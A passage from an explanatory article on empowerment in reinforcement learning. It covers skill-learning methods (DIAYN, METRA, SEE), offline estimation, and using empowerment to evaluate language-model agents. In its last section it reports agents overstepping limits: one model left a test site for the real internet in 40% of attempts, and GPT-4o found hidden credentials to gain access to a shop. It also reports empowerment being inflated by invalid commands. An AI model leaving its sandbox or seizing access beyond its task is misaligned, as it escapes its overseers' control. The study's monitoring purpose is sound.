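Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) answer the complaint about the source in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. They prove that a fixed uniform source has no disadvantage if the codes are continuous, because a flexible policy can relabel the codes differently in each state. Suppose z is a random number between 0 and 1. In the corner cell of the grid world, which has three possible outcomes, the policy can assign each third of the range to one outcome. In an open cell, which has five, it can divide the range into fifths.

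Choosing uniformly from a finite list of skills can fall short of the capacity. In the corner, the capacity is 1.58 bits. With four equally likely skills, two have to share an outcome, so the outcomes have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the mutual information is 1.5 bits. Making a skill choose randomly among the outcomes only lowers the mutual information. A learned source would reach the capacity by choosing the two redundant skills less often. Ji and colleagues give a noisy example with two skills, in which the uniform source achieves 0.311 bits out of a possible 0.322.

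So Božić and colleagues are right about DIAYN as originally built, but with 50 skills the loss in the corner is less than a thousandth of a bit. The number of skills is a tighter limit, because 50 skills can convey at most 5.64 bits, while an agent on an infinite grid has 5.93 bits of empowerment over five steps.

The relabelling proof is also about what a policy can represent, which training may not find. It doesn't explain the cheetah on its back either. Fifty distinguishable poses convey log2 50 bits whether or not they are useful, and changing the source distribution would not increase that.

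### Distance

Mutual information depends only on whether the decoder can tell skills apart, not on how far apart they end up. A robot with 16 skills can convey at most 4 bits, and it reaches that limit if it learns to hold 16 slightly different poses that the decoder can distinguish. Learning to walk would not increase the mutual information any further. The 2005 measure doesn't depend on distance either, but it counts every outcome the agent can reach, so distant places add to the total.

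Polani's group had already studied agents that could keep only a few behaviours. In *Impoverished empowerment*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv (2011) compressed the full list of action sequences in a grid world using the information bottleneck, a method for grouping inputs that have similar outcomes. They then kept the most typical sequence from each group. With three steps there were 64 sequences but only 16 possible end states, and 16 kept sequences covered them all. With a limit of 12, the agent dropped the states that were easiest to reach.

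With four sequences and no noise, the end points did not always fall into different rooms. When each action had a 5% chance of being replaced by a random one, the end points tended to spread out, because if they were close together, a random action could take the agent to another sequence's end point. With noise, mutual information therefore depends partly on the distance between end points. The randomness in DIAYN's policies serves a similar purpose. The evidence for the grid world is only a few example runs.

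Anthony and colleagues also extended the sequences they kept in stages, which reduced the search from about a billion 15-step sequences to 33,792. They acknowledge that they were no longer using empowerment to value states, but to select behaviour. Later research on skill learning made the same shift, but with closed-loop policies. Neither Gregor and colleagues nor Eysenbach and colleagues cite Anthony and colleagues' paper, so the resemblance is not evidence of influence.

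Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, made distance the objective. They replaced mutual information with a Wasserstein measure, which also takes into account how far apart the skills' states are. Their distance between two states is the smallest number of steps needed to get from one to the other, which makes sense even when the agent sees only images. In practice, a network φ maps each state to a point in a small space, z is a direction in that space, and METRA maximises

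E[ Σ (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z ], where ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1 for neighbouring states.

The reward for each step is the point's progress in the direction z. One step can move the point by at most one unit, so the agent can earn a large total reward only by reaching states that are many steps away. Moving back and forth between two poses earns nothing overall, because the rewards cancel out.

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments. Only METRA learned varied ways of moving a four-legged robot and a humanoid from camera images. The main score for the walking robots was how much ground they covered, which favours an objective based on distance. But METRA also did best on all five tests of reaching a given goal without further training. One weakness is that its distances are the same in both directions, so if a trip is quick one way and slow the other,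 METRA uses the shorter time.

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, including Eysenbach, disagreed about why METRA works. In *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024), they argue that mutual information skill learning (MISL) can largely explain it. They noticed that METRA's program limits step length only on average, so individual steps can exceed the limit. With an average limit, the objective for training φ is approximately a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and transitions. When they trained φ on that bound directly, METRA's simulated ant covered as much ground as before.

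The bound has one part that rewards transitions matching the agent's own skill and another that penalises transitions that would also match random skills. METRA trains φ on an objective close to the full bound but rewards the policy using only the first part. Zheng and colleagues kept this split in a simpler method, contrastive successor features, which performed roughly on par with METRA across six tasks. When they instead trained the policy to maximise the full bound, the ant failed to discover skills.

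Zheng and colleagues' experiments show that skill learning does not need the Wasserstein measure, but they also support Park and colleagues' main criticism, that maximising mutual information alone does not make an agent explore. Performance also depended on the form of the bound. The version that worked scores how well a transition matches a skill using METRA's own expression, (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, and performance collapsed with all three alternatives they tried.

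## Using skills to find empowered states

Empowerment was originally meant to give an agent a reason to prefer some states to others. The skill-learning methods produced agents that could run, jump and reach goals, but didn't give them such a reason. Two papers from October 2026, both led by Catherine Ji at Princeton University, return to the original purpose by using skills to measure how empowered a state is.

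### Potential and effective empowerment

The approach depends on a distinction that Capdepuy (2010), one of Polani's doctoral students at Hertfordshire, drew between empowerment and actual information flow. *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* describes empowerment as the most information an agent could send with some controller, whereas the actual information flow is the amount it sends with the controller it has.

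In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues restate this distinction for skills. Effective empowerment is the mutual information that a particular set of skills achieves from a given state, so it scores the skills. Potential empowerment is the most that any set of skills could achieve from that state, so it ranks states:

E_eff(π, s₀) = I(Z; S₊ | s₀)

E_pot(s₀) = max over π of E_eff(π, s₀)

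π is the policy that carries out the skills, and Z is the skill code. S₊ is the state in which the agent stops. It stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.99 it runs for 100 steps on average. Potential empowerment is still a capacity, as in 2005, but skills have replaced action sequences and a random stopping time has replaced the fixed horizon. The formula needs no separate maximum over the source, because a policy with continuous codes can relabel them.

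Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hiker on a mountain. A hiker who climbs to the peak and stays there could take any of the trails down, so the peak has high potential empowerment. Following one trail down uses that control and leaves the hiker with fewer options at the bottom. An agent therefore needs one policy for reaching the peak and a set of skills for coming down.

Skill learning from a fixed start teaches an agent skills but doesn't reward it for finding empowered states. If an agent begins every episode in the corner of the grid world and each skill lasts one step, its skills can convey at most 1.58 bits. They could convey 2.32 bits from an open cell, but the objective measures influence from the corner, so the agent gets no reward for moving to the open cell first. Longer skills do leave the corner, and some may pass through more empowered states. However, the objective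 rewards each skill for being recognisable, so a skill that ends in a distinctive dead end gets as much reward as one that ends at a crossroads.

### Two policies in one episode

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues add a policy that looks for good starting points. They call the method Skills Estimate Empowerment, or SEE. Its skill learner is a modified version of contrastive successor features, the simpler alternative to METRA from Zheng and colleagues. The decoder scores how well a code z matches the change from a start state to a later one:

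f(s₀, s₊, z) = z · (φ(s₊) − φ(s₀)) / 0.1

The original method compared neighbouring states, but SEE compares states a random number of steps apart so that the score f reflects lasting effects. SEE then subtracts the logarithm of the average of exp(f) over random codes z. This turns the score into an estimate of log q(z | s₀, s₊) − log p(z), the same kind of reward that Gregor and colleagues used in 2016.

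A further network, V(s₀, z), learns to predict the discounted average of this reward when skill z starts in s₀. Averaging V over the codes gives a lower bound on the state's empowerment:

average of V(s₀, z) ≤ I(Z; S₊ | s₀) ≤ E_pot(s₀)

The first inequality is the variational bound, and the second holds because no set of skills can do better than the best set. A high bound therefore means the state is empowered, but a low one may only mean that the agent hasn't learned the skills that would work there. Both inequalities assume an exact V, which a trained network can overestimate.

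The second policy has no skill code. Its reward in each state is the average of V over eight random codes, and it learns to maximise the discounted sum of this reward. In the robot tasks, it runs for the first 100 steps of an episode, then the program draws a code and runs that skill for the other 300. The agent therefore practises its skills in the states the second policy reaches, which improves the estimates there.

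This order mattered. When Ji and colleagues trained the two policies in separate episodes, both from the usual starting point, the agent still learned skills, but the second policy no longer found the middle of an arena and did not reliably reach a set of blocks. This is the most direct evidence that skills learned from one starting point are not enough to guide an agent to empowered states.

### What the agents did

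The largest test was Craftax-Classic, a fast version of the two-dimensional, Minecraft-style survival game Crafter. The agent sees only its surroundings, as a list of 1,345 numbers, and has 17 actions. After a billion steps, it unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode. The best earlier method based on intrinsic motivation had reached about 5.5 with the same amount of training. The billion steps don't include the extra ones SEE simulates to train its decoder, 0.9 for each step counted.

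The agent gathered wood and saplings, built a crafting table and made tools. Early in training it also enclosed itself with plants and tables when enemies appeared. A comparison agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to craft.

The other tests used simulated robots:

| Task | What counts as the outcome | What the second policy does | What the skills do |
|---|---|---|---|
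| Ant, a four-legged robot in an arena | All 42 state variables | Walks to the middle | Spread out across the arena |
| AntSoccer, the same arena with a ball | The ball's position | Walks to the ball | Kick and dribble it in different directions |
| BuilderBench, a gripper and three cubes | The cubes' positions | Moves behind the cubes and stays | Knock them in different directions |

Mohamed and Rezende's estimator and Latent-GCE did poorly on all three. Their agents barely moved in Ant and did not stay near the cubes. Latent-GCE sometimes reached the ball but kicked it into a corner, where the agent has little control over it. Both methods measure open-loop influence, the first over 30 actions and the second over 100, which is a severe handicap for a walking robot. Neither method had a complete public implementation, so Ji and colleagues had to write much of the code themselves, which may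 explain some of the instability. They did not run either method in Craftax.

### Choices the designers made

The choice of outcome strongly affected what the agent did in Ant and AntSoccer. Both environments contained a ball, but the agent sought it out only when the ball's position was the sole outcome. In Craftax, Ji and colleagues used the contents of the agent's inventory as the outcome. They left out health, hunger and thirst because control over health would include skills for losing it. Many of the game's achievements consist of collecting or making things, so this choice encourages the agent to pursue them without specifying any.

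They also changed the quantity that the decoder learns in the robot tasks. Empowerment is a conditional mutual information, measured from a given state S. In the robot tasks they used the joint mutual information, which has an extra term:

I(Z; S, S₊) = I(Z; S) + I(Z; S₊ | S)

The extra term, I(Z; S), is zero if the agent draws a new code in S. But the robots' decoder trains on pairs of states from the middle of a skill, when the robot's position already reveals part of the code, as it does in DADS. The joint quantity therefore includes the agent's earlier influence.

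Ji and colleagues accepted this because the conditional version overfitted in Ant. Its decoder learned to recognise skills from tiny movements, so the empowerment estimates rose while the second policy hardly moved the agent. In Craftax they kept the conditional version because the joint version's estimates collapsed, although its agent still unlocked many achievements. The conditional version copies a state and starts new skills from the copy, which is easy in a simulator but not with a physical robot.

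SEE's third choice was to leave the subtracted term out of the reward for the first 30% of training and then phase it in. The term is needed for a lower bound on empowerment, but it discourages the agent from exploring. In Craftax, using the full reward from the beginning led to far fewer achievements. Never including the term gave the best score, more than nine achievements, but V then no longer estimated this lower bound.

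### Does empowerment help with later tasks?

All these tests assume that it is good for an agent to be in an empowered state. In their review, Salge and colleagues called this the AI Empowerment Hypothesis, which holds that empowerment gives an agent a task-independent motivation that is "beneficial for a range of goal-oriented behaviour". They asked when maximising empowerment would help with a task specified later. *The Geometry of Empowerment* gives a partial answer.

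Ji and colleagues first prove that potential empowerment measures a kind of centrality:

E_pot(s₀) = min over q of max over p of KL(p ‖ q)

Each p is a distribution over future states that the agent can bring about from s₀, and q is a reference distribution. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. Solving the formula is like finding the smallest circle around a set of points, with q as its centre and empowerment as its radius. In the corner of the grid world, the agent can make any of three outcomes certain. The best q gives each outcome a probability of 1/3, so each certain outcome is log2 3, or 1.58 bits, from q.

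This centrality depends on what the agent can do next, so a central state may not be in the middle of the map. In one of their grid worlds, a key at the top of a hallway opened extra areas. The empowered agent fetched the key and then went to the middle of the newly opened space.

The same quantity also measures how much an agent gains by committing to a skill. Suppose the agent in the corner has to end up in one particular cell and can start again after each failure. If it picks one of the three useful skills at random each time, it needs three tries on average. With the right skill it needs one, and the difference between the logarithms of these two numbers is again 1.58 bits. This helps explain why doors are empowering, because an agent in a doorway can quickly reach either side by committing to it. In grids divided by a wall, the most empowered cells were at the door when γ was 0.95,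 but could be in the middle of each half when γ was 0.5.

The result closest to the hypothesis concerns tabular worlds, which have a finite list of states. After the agent has learned its skills, each state receives a random reward. These rewards are isotropic, meaning they are independent, with mean zero and equal variance. The agent sees the rewards and picks the skill with the highest expected reward. Ji and colleagues prove that this expected reward, averaged over the random draws, is at least about half the skills' mutual information in nats.

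If all the skills did the same thing, choosing among them would gain nothing, so the average reward would be zero. With two states and a skill that reliably reaches each, the mutual information is 0.69 nats. The theorem then guarantees an average reward of at least 0.34, while the true average is 0.80. This guarantee gets looser as the number of distinct skills grows.

Empowerment gives only a lower bound, so the more empowered of two states can still be the worse place to wait for a task. Suppose an agent in state A can reliably reach two places. In state B it can aim for any of three, but it succeeds only 80% of the time and otherwise lands in one of the other two at random. State A has 1 bit of empowerment and state B has 0.66. If each place has an independent random reward with a standard deviation of 1, the best skill earns 0.56 on average from A and 0.59 from B, because the third option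 more than makes up for the lower reliability.

The guarantee does not hold at all in continuous worlds. An agent could have a million perfectly distinguishable end points within a millimetre of each other, giving it almost 20 bits of empowerment. If rewards change smoothly with position, all of these end points give nearly the same reward. Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment can grow without limit while the benefit of choosing a skill shrinks towards zero.

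Similarly, when Ji and colleagues replaced the decoder's formula with a more flexible network in the Ant experiments, the empowerment estimates rose but the ant moved around less. In AntSoccer, the ball visited 280 of the arena's 576 squares with the flexible decoder and 539 with the original. On the robot tasks, SEE also adds random noise to the states when it trains the decoder, so that skills have to produce differences larger than the noise. Someone has to choose how much noise to add, as in the 2011 work on continuous worlds.

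The guarantee can also fail in a tabular world if some states matter more than others. A room with ten light switches offers 10 bits of control, but this doesn't help if the only reward is food behind a door operated by a single lever elsewhere. Ji and colleagues prove that a state can have arbitrarily high empowerment and still give almost no advantage when rewards are distributed this unevenly. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) notes a related limit proved in earlier work: skill learning based on mutual information does not produce an optimal skill for every possible reward.

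The AI Empowerment Hypothesis has been proved for agents that have no information about which states will matter, in worlds with a finite number of states. For robots, the evidence comes from experiments in which the designers had already chosen the relevant variables.

### Empowerment from recorded data

SEE has to run its skills to find out what they do. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) estimates potential empowerment from recordings of another agent's behaviour. The recordings contain states, actions and next states, but no skill codes, so a decoder cannot be trained on them.

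Garg and colleagues instead train a model for each of 50 skills that predicts where the agent would be at a random later time. Each prediction builds on another one:

p(s₊ | s, a, z) = (1 − γ) · [s₊ = s] + γ · E[p(s₊ | s′, z)]

The bracket is 1 if the agent stops where it is and 0 otherwise. The second term uses the model's own prediction from the next state, s′, so a single recorded step is enough for one update, even if the agent in the recording was doing something else. The program adjusts the skills to make their predicted futures easier to tell apart, with a penalty for straying from the recorded actions. The remaining difference between the futures is the empowerment estimate. A little noise in the skills' actions keeps nearly identical paths from counting as fully distinct.

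On simulated tasks, the estimate was high near a ball and at the junctions of a maze, and low at the entrance to a teleporter with a random destination. In one recording, it rose as an ant approached the ball and dropped sharply when the ant kicked it away. Four older estimators, adapted to recorded data, did not produce comparable maps. The true values are unknown for these tasks, so Garg and colleagues judged the maps by whether they looked sensible.

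They then used the estimates to help a new agent explore, although Salge and his co-authors had said that empowerment was not designed for that. Simply rewarding empowerment would keep the agent in highly empowered states. To avoid this, Garg and colleagues trained a network to predict the highest empowerment along the agent's whole path, including states it had already visited, so the agent was rewarded for reaching an empowered state and not penalized for leaving it. The bonus faded to zero halfway through training.

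With the bonus, the agent learned to reach goals faster and more often in five of nine combinations of task and recorded data, and did about as well as without it in the other four. Combining the bonus with a standard novelty bonus also worked better than the novelty bonus alone in three of the four environments. Empowerment guides the agent to where exploration is likely to be useful, while the goals still give it a reason to move on.

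### Language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) uses effective empowerment to evaluate, rather than train, language model agents that browse websites or call software tools. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between an agent's next action and a later state, averaged over the states the agent visits. It isn't maximized over possible action distributions, so an agent that doesn't know how to use its options gets a low score even in a state that offers many.

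EELMA converts the text of observations and actions into lists of numbers. It then learns two scores for how well a later observation fits the present one, only one of which takes the action into account. The average difference between the scores estimates how much knowing the action helps predict what happens later. In text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, these estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with values computed by counting. EELMA remained accurate when different sentences described the same state, whereas counting failed.

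Song and colleagues propose empowerment as a proxy for general capability when there are no task scores. In the grid world, asking a model to reason step by step before acting raised its empowerment from 0.01 to 0.19 bits, and its task reward rose too. They also tested four models, including GPT-4o and o3, on WebArena, a set of realistic websites. Empowerment and reward had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 on three kinds of site, though four models are a small sample for such correlations. The two had no clear relationship on the shopping site, where the tasks also required reasoning about prices.

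The measure can also reward the wrong kind of influence. One model did badly on a copy of Reddit but had fairly high empowerment, because it left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its attempts. In a customer-service test where every model failed most tasks, the smallest models had the highest empowerment. Their made-up, invalid commands produced many different error messages, which the estimator counted as outcomes under the agent's control.

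In another experiment, an agent had to find a hidden username and password before it could manage an online shop. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid credentials had an average empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the negative figure reflects estimation error. Song and colleagues suggest that such jumps in empowerment could help people notice when an agent gains access to something important, without listing every such action in advance.
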